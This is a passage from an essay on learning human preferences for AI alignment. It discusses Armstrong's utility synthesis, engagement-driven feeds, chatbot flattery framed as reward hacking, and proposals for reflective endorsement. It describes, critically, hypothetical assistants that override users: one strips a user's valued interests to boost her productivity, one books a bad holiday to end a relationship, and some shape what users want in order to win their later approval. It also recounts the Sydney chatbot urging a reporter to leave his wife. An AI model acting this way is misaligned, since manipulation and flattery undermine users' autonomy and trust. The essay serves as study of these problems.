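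Some people also doubt that anyone has preferences at more than two levels, and even Stanovich's account stops at about three. If there are only two, the conflict can't keep moving upwards, so one part of Kulveit and Hadshar's objection no longer applies. The other part becomes stronger, because when two second-level preferences conflict, as John's do, the person has no higher-level preference to settle the conflict. An AI that asked about a third level would probably get an answer, but the person might be making it up on the spot.

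*Some Comments* is sceptical about the quality of such answers. People often say things about how to reason that would be disastrous if anyone acted on them. They are also unreliable about how to combine their preferences, so an AI that consults them at each level, without an overall model of them to keep the answers consistent, would become less trustworthy with every level it added. The writer also suspects that Armstrong is specifying too many parts by hand, and that large models with a lot of computing power might solve some of these problems better. Such models might well improve the first step, but they would still need normative assumptions. The writer seems to agree in the discussion below the post, where he says that designers always have to supply part of the method for generalising beyond the data.

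Huck is a useful test because he would give the AI a bad higher-order preference: contempt for his own sympathy for Jim. Suppose that sympathy has a weight of 8 and his sense of duty to report Jim has a weight of 5. If his contempt lowers the weight of sympathy by 2, sympathy outweighs duty by 6 to 5 and he protects Jim. If it lowers it by 4, duty outweighs sympathy by 5 to 4. Weighing the preferences this way is better than always following the higher-order one, since a strong desire can survive mild disapproval. But it makes Jim's freedom depend on how strongly Huck happens to feel.

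Armstrong would correct preferences that depend on false beliefs, but he doesn't think a synthesis can be intrinsically wrong if it reflects preferences that went into it. It can be wrong only from the point of view of the person he started with. If Huck's rule about property doesn't rest on a factual mistake, the procedure will keep it.

People may well also object on principle to a machine telling them "this is what you really want," whatever the function contains. In the earlier essay, Armstrong says he isn't sure how to resolve this, or whether he needs to. If a person would object equally to every possible function, the objection gives no reason to choose one over another. If they would object to some more than others, the AI can treat that as one more preference. This reasoning is logical, but it won't reassure people who object to having a machine decide at all.

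Armstrong thinks his method can cope with contradictory, changeable and manipulable preferences. He regards preferences that don't cover the situation at hand as the hardest problem. For example, he imagines a race of people bred to want to be slaves, although they don't enjoy it. Our objections to slavery assume that slaves are unwilling and that people mostly enjoy getting what they want, so we have no settled preference about this case. The robot has the same difficulty when a purple cube arrives on the belt. It could ignore the cube, treat it as partly red, or use one of the spare bins, and all three options fit its existing preferences.

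For this reason he would prefer to avoid futures in which our moral categories break down, because he thinks such futures are more likely to contain great losses than great gains. His later work is about what to do when the categories do break down. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he compares this to physics after the ether was abandoned. The older results didn't become worthless, but physicists had to find a new framework and extend the results into it. The comparison is encouraging, but physicists could test their new framework with experiments, and it is less clear how to test one for a person's values.

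### Does a person have to become consistent?

All of this assumes that a single utility function is worth having. Armstrong wants one because it is stable, not because it is elegant. In his view, people whose preferences don't amount to a utility function lose things they value for no reason, and their preferences drift in directions that nobody chose. He thinks we may as well choose the function deliberately, since people will feel pressure to become consistent anyway as they get better at altering their own minds. He mentions investment bankers who have, within limits, trained themselves to maximise expected money.

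Armstrong's own example of inconsistency suggests that the pressure to be consistent is fairly weak. Someone swaps a chocolate mousse for a cherry pie, then the cherry pie for a maple pie. They would also swap the maple pie for the mousse, but they notice that they are going in a circle and stop, so a money pump would get little out of them. Armstrong objects that they end up with the maple pie only because of the order in which the desserts arrived.

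On an alignment forum, one participant claimed that inconsistent agents want to become consistent, and another offered himself as a counterexample. One person is enough to refute a claim about all agents, but some of Lichtenstein and Slovic's students and Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants also left their conflicts as they were after seeing them. These cases don't refute the weaker claim that people tend to remove an inconsistency once it causes them large losses. But people can do that one conflict at a time, as the dessert eater does, without wanting all of their preferences to fit a single function.

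Armstrong can reply that a utility function need not be simple. When asked about someone who *wants* the order of events to shape their preferences, he says a function can capture that too, if it takes into account what the person has seen and when. This makes his proposal more flexible but weakens the argument for it. If a utility function can represent even preferences that look absurdly inconsistent, then the person in the forum's counterexample may already have one, and nobody has given him a reason to change. The remaining argument is about drift, which isn't always bad. Wilfred Owen's values changed a great deal during the war, in ways he hadn't planned, and few people would wish he had fixed them in 1914.

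*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, challenges three assumptions that AI researchers often make when they learn about people from behaviour: that people approximately maximise expected utility, that a utility or reward function can represent their preferences, and that preferences adequately represent their values. It also argues that a rational agent need not obey expected utility theory, and that the theory doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable.

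A single utility function may not fit a person's preferences because some values may be incommensurable, meaning that there is no common scale on which to compare them. Suppose Ruth can't rank life in a convent against life as a singer. If the two had equal utility, she would have to prefer a slightly better-paid singing career to the convent. But she may find that the extra money doesn't settle the choice, and then no utility function fits her preferences. Her preferences are still consistent, and her indecision doesn't come from a lack of information.

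She could still end up with less money and nothing in return if she left the better-paid career for the convent, which she doesn't rank lower, and then left the convent for the worse-paid career, which she doesn't rank lower than the convent. She can prevent this by never accepting an option that is worse than one she has already given up. What she may choose then depends on what she has turned down before. Armstrong would call that a utility function over histories, and he may be right, but it doesn't rank the convent and the stage on one scale.

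The disagreement therefore matters most when somebody other than Ruth has to act. An AI that assigns a number to each life will push her towards the one with the higher number, even if the difference is small and comes from a technical choice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have AI systems follow standards suited to their social role instead of maximising anyone's preferences. The people affected would negotiate and agree on these standards, which could require the AI to leave a choice like this one to Ruth. Armstrong's function could require the same, but only if she cares enough about choosing for herself and the AI has found that preference and given it enough weight.

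## Feeds and AI assistants that serve a divided user

Under Armstrong's procedure, an AI would find out what people think of their own desires before acting on those desires. The systems that already choose what people read and watch mostly skip this step and learn from behaviour. Someone who keeps scrolling through posts she would rather not read produces much the same data as someone who enjoys them.

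### The host who refills the bowl

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare an online platform to a party host who sees that a guest has nearly emptied a bowl of crisps, concludes that she loves them, and fetches more. He may be right, but she may be hoping that he will move the bowl out of reach, even while she takes another handful. If she had been eating salad, he could safely have refilled the bowl. The host means well but wrongly assumes that people want whatever they consume.

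Their model puts numbers on the story. Suppose Ruth reads a feed of posts in the evening. Some posts appeal to her impulses, and after one of those she goes straight on to the next without considering whether to stop. After any other post, she thinks about whether to stay. She also thinks before opening the app, and allows for the chance that she will get stuck. Four numbers describe her situation:

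- v is the average value of a post to her, on reflection, while she is still interested.
- W is the value of what she could otherwise do in the time it takes to read a post.
- q is the chance, after each post, that she is still interested.
- p is the chance that a post appeals to her impulses. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

On average, Ruth stays interested for 1/(1 − q) posts and gains v − W from each. She would then like to leave, but reads another p/(1 − p) posts on impulse. These are worth nothing to her, and each costs her W. Therefore:

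- posts read = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)
- value of the visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the value would be negative, she doesn't open the app. With v at 1.5 and W at 1, different feeds give these results:

| Feed | q | p | Posts read | Value to Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Posts that hold her interest for longer | 0.923 | 0 | 13 | 6.5 |
| Posts that are more moreish | 0.90 | 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
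| Posts that are more moreish still | 0.90 | 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| Slightly more than that | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

The company running the feed can count the posts but can't observe the last column. Two of its experiments each raise engagement from 10 posts to 13, and it can't tell from the length of Ruth's visits that one helped her and the other cut what she gets from the feed by more than half. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the company changes only moreishness, the feed with the highest engagement is worth nothing to the user. If the feed becomes any more moreish than that, she quits the app. The model therefore explains why a very heavy user might suddenly delete her account after a long series of changes that all looked like successes to the company.

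Some moreishness can be good for her. Suppose posts that appeal more to impulse are also somewhat more enjoyable, so that v rises by 0.4 × p. Ruth then does best when p is 0.5. She reads 11 posts and the visit is worth 6, more than with the original feed. But if the company keeps raising p, engagement climbs to between 18 and 19 posts, and the visit is again worth nothing.

The problem arises in the model even without greed, since the platform's only goal is to make its users happy. A charity that wrote a browser plug-in to reorder Ruth's feed based on what she reads would make the same mistake, because it would have the same data.

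Kleinberg and colleagues openly choose to count the reflective preferences as the person's actual ones, and the model relies on that choice. Someone who thinks impulses should count too would calculate the last column differently. We also can't tell from the numbers whether Ruth disowns her impulse to scroll. She would be better off without it, as she would be without her lunchtime craving for a hamburger, but she might regard the impulse as a nuisance rather than a fault.

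### What people say about the posts they are shown

Experiments in which people stop using social media provide some evidence that feeds serve them badly. Kleinberg and colleagues cite several, including Allcott and colleagues (2022), in which people induced to stay off social media seemed no less happy, and some seemed happier. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, mention a randomised study from before the 2018 American elections. People who lost access to Facebook followed the news less, became less polarised and reported greater well-being. These results count against the assumption that people use a platform because it makes them happier. They don't show which posts are to blame or what users think of their own wish to read them.

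*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) came closer by asking people about individual posts. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users of Twitter (now X). A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm had chosen for each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed, which the person would have seen without the algorithm. Participants read both sets in a random order. For each tweet, they described the emotions it expressed and the emotions it made them feel, and said whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

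The algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for two minutes. A preprint with the same title (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that, compared with the most recent tweets, the algorithm's selection expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations), more partisanship and more hostility to the reader's political opponents (by 0.24 each). Readers also felt worse about the other side (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own (by 0.08). Yet they did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm picked for them, even though experiments at Twitter had found that the ranked feed kept people on the site for longer.

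Milli and colleagues also built a third timeline for each person from the collected tweets that the person most wanted to see. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility. It may also have contained more tweets that agreed with their politics, so giving people what they ask for could make feeds less hostile but more politically one-sided.

The gap between what people click on and what they say in the survey is not by itself evidence that they disown a desire. Clicking and answering a survey are two ways to express a preference, just as choosing and pricing are for bets, and people may weigh different features in each. The survey drew attention to hostility by asking about it, and some participants may have wanted to seem more civil than they are. To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to ask people what they think of their own interest in angry tweets. Someone who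 reads them eagerly but wishes she didn't is divided in the way John is about cigarettes, while someone who reads them to keep an eye on her opponents may be content with the habit.

A larger gap appeared when researchers asked about values instead of tweets. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 American users of X in the autumn of 2024. Participants reported their own values using a standard list of 19, such as tradition, caring and security. A language model trained on human judgements labelled the values expressed in posts. For each person, the researchers correlated the ranking of values in the person's report with the ranking in the posts. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are the same, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

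People followed accounts that roughly shared their values (a correlation of 0.30). But from among the posts by those accounts, the algorithm tended to promote the ones that did not (−0.15). The difference between the parties was considerable:

| Correlation with the person's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the algorithm promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts the person liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
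| Posts the person reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts the person replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

In a replication, the figure for promoted posts was again clearly negative for Democrats (−0.20) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.04).

Epstein and colleagues suspect replies are responsible. People like and repost what they agree with, but many replies are arguments. Only 6.8% of engagements were replies, but X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At that maximum, if every other engagement counted as one like, replies would supply about two-thirds of the total weight (6.8 × 27 ≈ 184, against 93 for everything else). A Democrat who argues with posts she dislikes would then get more of them, and arguing with those would bring still more.

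They have not tested this mechanism causally, and they have little evidence about replies. Participants' own engagement came to 961 events from 149 people, of which only about 65 would be replies. If the explanation is right, it describes a simpler failure than the one in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. A woman who replies to a post to say that it is cruel may stand by her reply completely. She isn't acting on a desire she disowns, and she hasn't changed her mind. The algorithm has treated her objection as a sign that she wants more such posts. Its designers could largely correct that by giving replies less weight. Reading Ruth's behaviour more carefully would not solve the problem of the crisps, because on impulse she really does want the next post.

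Platforms already make some use of people's stated wishes. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop at which 18 experts on seven large platforms agreed that many companies predict how users would answer questions such as "How interested are you in this post?" and use the predictions in their rankings. The experts also agreed that this can make users more likely to stay with a platform, so it need not lose a company money. But rankings still depend mostly on engagement, partly because people click far more often than they fill in surveys, so systems have much less survey data to learn from.

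### Answers that people like to hear

Chatbots learn more from people's approval than from their scrolling. In the usual method, people rate or compare answers, and developers train a reward model to predict those judgements. They then adjust the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Ratings seem better than click counts because they at least express an opinion, though people can also give high ratings on impulse.

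Suppose Ruth's sister asks for a loan to keep the shop open, and Ruth asks an AI assistant whether to refuse. One answer praises her for setting healthy boundaries. Another asks whether she would hesitate if a friend had made the same request. Ruth rates the flattering answer 9 out of 10 and the candid one 6. A week later, after talking to her sister, she would rate them 4 and 8. A developer who collects only the immediate ratings will train the assistant to flatter her.

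In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) classify flattery as reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers intended. They also warn that vulnerable people may come to depend emotionally on assistants trained to be as engaging as possible. They point out that an observer can't tell from a user's satisfaction alone whether the system has understood the user's wishes or subtly manipulated the user.

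People can like a flattering answer for different reasons, which call for different remedies. Ruth may believe the praise. That would be a mistake of fact, like Fred's about the diamond, and it would help to tell her that the assistant praises nearly everyone who asks. Or she may already know this, enjoy the praise anyway, and think less of herself for it. More information won't remove that desire, which conflicts with her own values. She may also enjoy the praise without regret, perhaps because she had already decided and only wanted encouragement. A single rating of 9 is compatible with all three cases. Researchers could learn more by telling people how often the assistant praises its users, asking them to rate the same answers again later, and asking whether they would want an assistant that gave them such answers less often.

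Reliance on approval is common in research as well as in products. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) annotated 94 papers about aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in. A researcher who treats preferences as values has no way to describe what is wrong with Ruth's 9. The team searched for work citing four influential papers, three of which have "human preferences" or "human feedback" in their titles, so the sample probably leans towards researchers who work with preferences. It also ends in 2024, but it includes some of the most cited work in the field.

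### The output, the parts or the whole

Kulveit and Hadshar (2023), in *The self-unalignment problem*, argue that most proposals for alignment have this gap. Researchers usually describe an AI as aligned with a human when it does what she wants. Kulveit and Hadshar ask whether the human is aligned with herself. If she isn't, "what she wants" has several meanings, and an AI could satisfy one by violating another.

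They illustrate this with a toy model of a person, which consists of:

- parts, each with its own goals or preferences;
- a model of the world, which all the parts share;
- an aggregation rule, which turns what the parts want into what the person does.

An AI could take as its target the output of the aggregation rule, which is what the person ends up saying or doing. In Kulveit and Hadshar's example, someone asks an assistant to help them be more productive at work. The assistant notices that the person also pays attention to friends, family, sport and art, and that they would work more if they stopped caring about these things. Suppose Ruth makes the same request. Her concern for her work has strength 4, her concern for her father 3 and her concern for her choir 3, and she divides her attention in proportion, so work gets 40% of it. If the assistant could make her indifferent to the choir,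 work would get 4/7, or about 57%. The assistant would have done what she asked by removing something she values. A capable assistant might realise that she would object and do it anyway, because its target is her request.

Alternatively, the AI could serve the person's parts directly instead of following the request. In the holiday example, someone asks for help choosing a nice destination for a trip with their partner. The assistant simulates years of the person's reflection and concludes that they are staying in the relationship only because they are afraid of living alone. It books somewhere horrible to provoke a quarrel that will end the relationship. The person might have decided to leave after enough thought, but they haven't decided that, and the assistant has replaced their way of settling conflicts between their parts with its own.

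The remaining option is to train a large model to represent the whole person, including the parts, the world model and the aggregation rule, and then give all of them more computing power. Kulveit and Hadshar think this is roughly what happens when developers ignore the problem. Some values are harder to compute than others, and nobody knows whether the parts would keep their relative influence as they became more capable. If the parts have to share computing power between working out what they value and predicting the world, those with simple values will have an advantage. Ruth's wish to earn more might be easier to scale up than her sense of what she owes her father. The result could then depend more on how the system grew than on what she originally cared about.

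Their last example is a conversation in which Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot, told a reporter that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Most people saw this as an obvious failure. Kulveit and Hadshar reply that the reporter presumably wanted to stay married, but also wanted a shocking story, and he got one. They use the example to show that if designers don't say which part of a person counts, they can describe almost any behaviour as aligned with some part. They don't claim that the chatbot was well aligned.

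The toy model helps expose such ambiguities, but it gives no special standing to Ruth's disapproval of her envy. The disapproval is just one more part of her, much as Watson complained that Frankfurt's second-order desires are only more desires. An AI that served all her parts would have to serve the envy too, and it could not count removing the envy as a clear improvement, because the envious part would be worse off. To treat the envy as a fault and the choir as a legitimate interest, the AI needs to know which of her parts Ruth endorses, though her endorsements may also conflict.

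### Three ways to get a considered verdict

Several recent proposals try to supply this missing judgement. They differ in what they measure and in whose verdict they trust.

In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) rely on the judgement a person reaches after a conversation. In their main study, 21 participants watched a simulated agent pick apples on a small grid where other agents had orchards, and taught a system what they meant by "respectful" behaviour. Each participant first critiqued a few varied examples. A language model guessed which features the participant was using, suggested others and asked whether they mattered, then asked about the example it was least sure of. Finally, the model used the whole conversation to judge new examples on the participant's behalf. In a smaller study, nine people did the same for dilemmas in which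 a self-driving car must harm one group or another.

The system's judgements matched participants' own labels better than those of a similar system without the reflective dialogue:

| | Respectful behaviour (21 people) | Car dilemmas (9 people) |
|---|---|---|
| With reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Without it | 59% | 53% |
| A small neural network trained on 30 of the person's labels | 59% | 79% |

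The figures for respectful behaviour are adjusted for the unequal number of respectful and disrespectful examples. The dialogue needed only four to six examples, which helps when people have little patience for labelling. But on the car dilemmas, the participants' labels alone were a better guide once there were 30 of them. Blair and colleagues used GPT-3.5, and a newer model might do better.

The more serious difficulty is that participants labelled the test examples just after the dialogue. Several told interviewers that the system's suggestions had changed what they meant by respect, so the system may have predicted their labels better partly because it had influenced them. People who have just been asked whether it matters that an agent collects rubbish before apples are likely to have it in mind a few minutes later. Blair and colleagues regard the revisions as a benefit of reflection,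 and they may be right. We could be more confident that the dialogue had helped participants work out their own view if they gave the same labels a month later, or after talking to a system that made different suggestions. The study also asked people to judge an agent's conduct, not their own desires, so it doesn't show that the method would detect something like envy.

Edelman and colleagues want systems to record why people choose as they do. They object that a preference ordering treats an addiction, a fashion and a lifelong commitment alike, and that written principles such as "be helpful" are too vague to reason with. They propose "thick models of value", which limit what can count as a value without deciding which values people should have. Their leading example is a method by Klingefjord and others that defines a value as what a person pays attention to when making a meaningful choice.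 A language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Someone may first say that ChatGPT should tell her not to, because of the Bible. On reflection, they may find that they care about whether she can talk to older people she trusts, and whether her decision fits her own faith and conscience.

Participants then compare the values they have described by judging whether someone who moved from one to another in that situation would become wiser. The researchers combine these judgements into a "moral graph" that shows which values people consider wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% thought the process and its result were fair, even if their own value was not ranked wisest.

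This method could help with Ruth's feed. If she says that she uses it to keep in touch with friends, a system that has recorded what she means by keeping in touch has some reason not to count an hour of strangers' quarrels as success. Other people also assess each value, which is a safeguard that Blair and colleagues' dialogue lacks, but it depends on those people's judgment. In Huck's town, most neighbours would have said that a boy becomes wiser when he learns to respect property and stops being ruled by pity. The 89% figure measures how fair the process seemed, and people can agree that a process is fair even when it leads to a bad result. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that their programme is still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

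Kanwal and Tran instead trust the person's later self. In their framework, a person's preferences are part of the situation that an AI changes, along with the person's beliefs and the outside world. The AI tries to improve the person's well-being over a whole period, subject to constraints. One of these, reflective endorsement, says that when the person looks back from the end of the period, with the preferences they have by then, their dissatisfaction must stay below a set limit:

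D(τ; θ<sub>T</sub>) < ε,

where τ is everything that happened, θ<sub>T</sub> is the person's preferences at the end, and ε is the limit. This would catch the flattering advice if Ruth regretted it a week later.

| What the system learns from | Whose verdict it trusts | How it could distort that verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks and time spent | The person acting on impulse or habit | By making posts more moreish |
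| Survey answers about single posts (Milli and colleagues) | The person, just after reading | By the choice and wording of questions |
| A reflective dialogue (Blair and colleagues) | The person, just after a conversation with the system | By suggesting what to consider |
| Values and comparisons between them (Edelman and colleagues) | The person on reflection, then other participants | By steering the interview |
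| Later endorsement (Kanwal and Tran) | The person at the end of the period | By changing the person during the period |

### Approval that the system produced

The last row of the table carries an obvious danger, because an assistant can win a user's later endorsement by changing what the user wants. Suppose Ruth thinks that 10 posts make a good evening. One assistant shows her 12 an evening, and after some months she is mildly dissatisfied because she still thinks 10 would be better. Another shows her 30 and gradually gets her used to it, until she thinks 30 is right and, looking back, has no complaint. If later endorsement were the only test, the second assistant would do better, although it showed her three times as many posts as she originally wanted.

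Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that an AI judged only by whether it satisfies people's preferences could succeed by shaping what people come to want, and they add further constraints partly for that reason. The most relevant, bounded influence, compares the person's preferences with those they would have had under some baseline, such as minimal intervention by the AI, and limits both the difference at any one time and the total over the whole period. If the limit at any one time were 3 posts, and Ruth's ideal number would have stayed at 10 without the assistant, the assistant would not be allowed to move it to 30. Under a separate constraint, the AI must not increase people's factual errors about matters that affect their preferences.

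These limits rule out the crudest manipulation, but they depend heavily on the baseline. If Ruth would otherwise have spent her evenings on a feed that got her used to 28 posts, then moving her to 30 counts as a change of only 2. Kanwal and Tran leave the choice of baseline open but suggest that in education it might be what a human tutor would have done.

A limit on the amount of influence also doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones of the same size. Suppose one assistant helps Ruth lose her envy, another persuades her that there is nothing wrong with it, and the two changes are equally large. Both leave her without inner conflict, which satisfies another of Kanwal and Tran's constraints, and neither requires a false belief about the shop or her sister. At the end of the period, she would approve of either change. The remaining constraint, that an AI should keep a person's options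 open when it is unsure what they want, doesn't clearly favour either assistant. The AI would have to choose by estimating her well-being from her behaviour and feedback, which it also affects.

The present Ruth could settle the matter, since she wants to lose the envy and would be horrified to learn that she was going to make peace with it. We could therefore let an AI change a person's desires only if the person agrees beforehand and still approves afterwards. This rule would protect Gandhi from the pill that makes him want to kill, because he refuses it in advance. But it would also have kept an AI from helping Wilfred Owen towards pacifism, because he would not have agreed to that when he was an enthusiastic recruit. And it would not have protected Huck, who would gladly have given up his sympathy for Jim and might never have missed it.

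Another possible check is based on the gym experiment, in which many people accepted both contracts to exercise more and contracts to exercise less. Researchers could, within ethical limits, randomly assign people to assistants that encourage opposite changes, then ask everyone whether they approve of the result. If nearly everyone approves of whichever change they got, researchers learn little from that approval. They learn more if one group has regrets and the other doesn't. The test would show how easily an assistant can produce approval, though not which change is right for any particular person.

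Kanwal and Tran accept that their framework needs further moral commitments about which changes count as improvements. They also argue that avoiding influence altogether isn't realistic. They discuss an earlier approach by Carroll and others, under which an AI may act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person might come to have. Doing nothing always passes that test, and Kanwal and Tran think it would often be the only option that does.

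### Why neutral wording would not help

Someone who saw this as a measurement problem might propose the remedies that work for framing effects. Every platform could show posts in the same neutral layout, and every assistant could ask its questions in several wordings and average the answers. A standard timetable would be enough to stop Ruth's ranking of the two trains from flipping.

A standard layout would leave the numbers in her feed much the same, because in the example she already saw every post in the same format, and her visit still became less valuable as the posts became more moreish. She wanted to see the next post and also wanted to stop, even though the choice was described in only one way. Similarly, the assistant can praise Ruth's boundaries in ten different ways, and if she enjoys praise, she will rate all of them highly. Averaging those ratings would only give the developer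 a more precise measurement of a desire that she may not want the assistant to serve.

The developer could treat clicks and survey answers as two noisy measurements of one preference and average them, but this has a different defect. If Ruth's clicks imply that she wants 15 posts and her considered answer is 10, the feed would aim for 12 or 13. That is a reasonable compromise if she has no settled view and the two methods are equally good evidence. But if she disowns the impulse behind the extra five posts, the average gives half the weight to an impulse she was trying to escape.

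Some changes in presentation do help. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that features such as autoplay and enforced breaks affect how much of a session runs on impulse. If a feed stops after ten posts and waits for Ruth to press a button, the pause helps by giving her a chance to consider whether she wants to go on. It doesn't make her rank the same options consistently when they are described differently. She could also have a perfectly stable ranking and choose to continue every time, yet wish she were someone who stopped.

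Developers still need to control for framing when a system asks people what they endorse. Ruth might say that she wants "less time-wasting" in her feed but not "fewer funny videos", and a developer who asked only one of those questions would get a misleading answer. Careful wording can make her judgment of her own desires more reliable, but the system still has to ask for that judgment, or it will keep treating her impulses as instructions.
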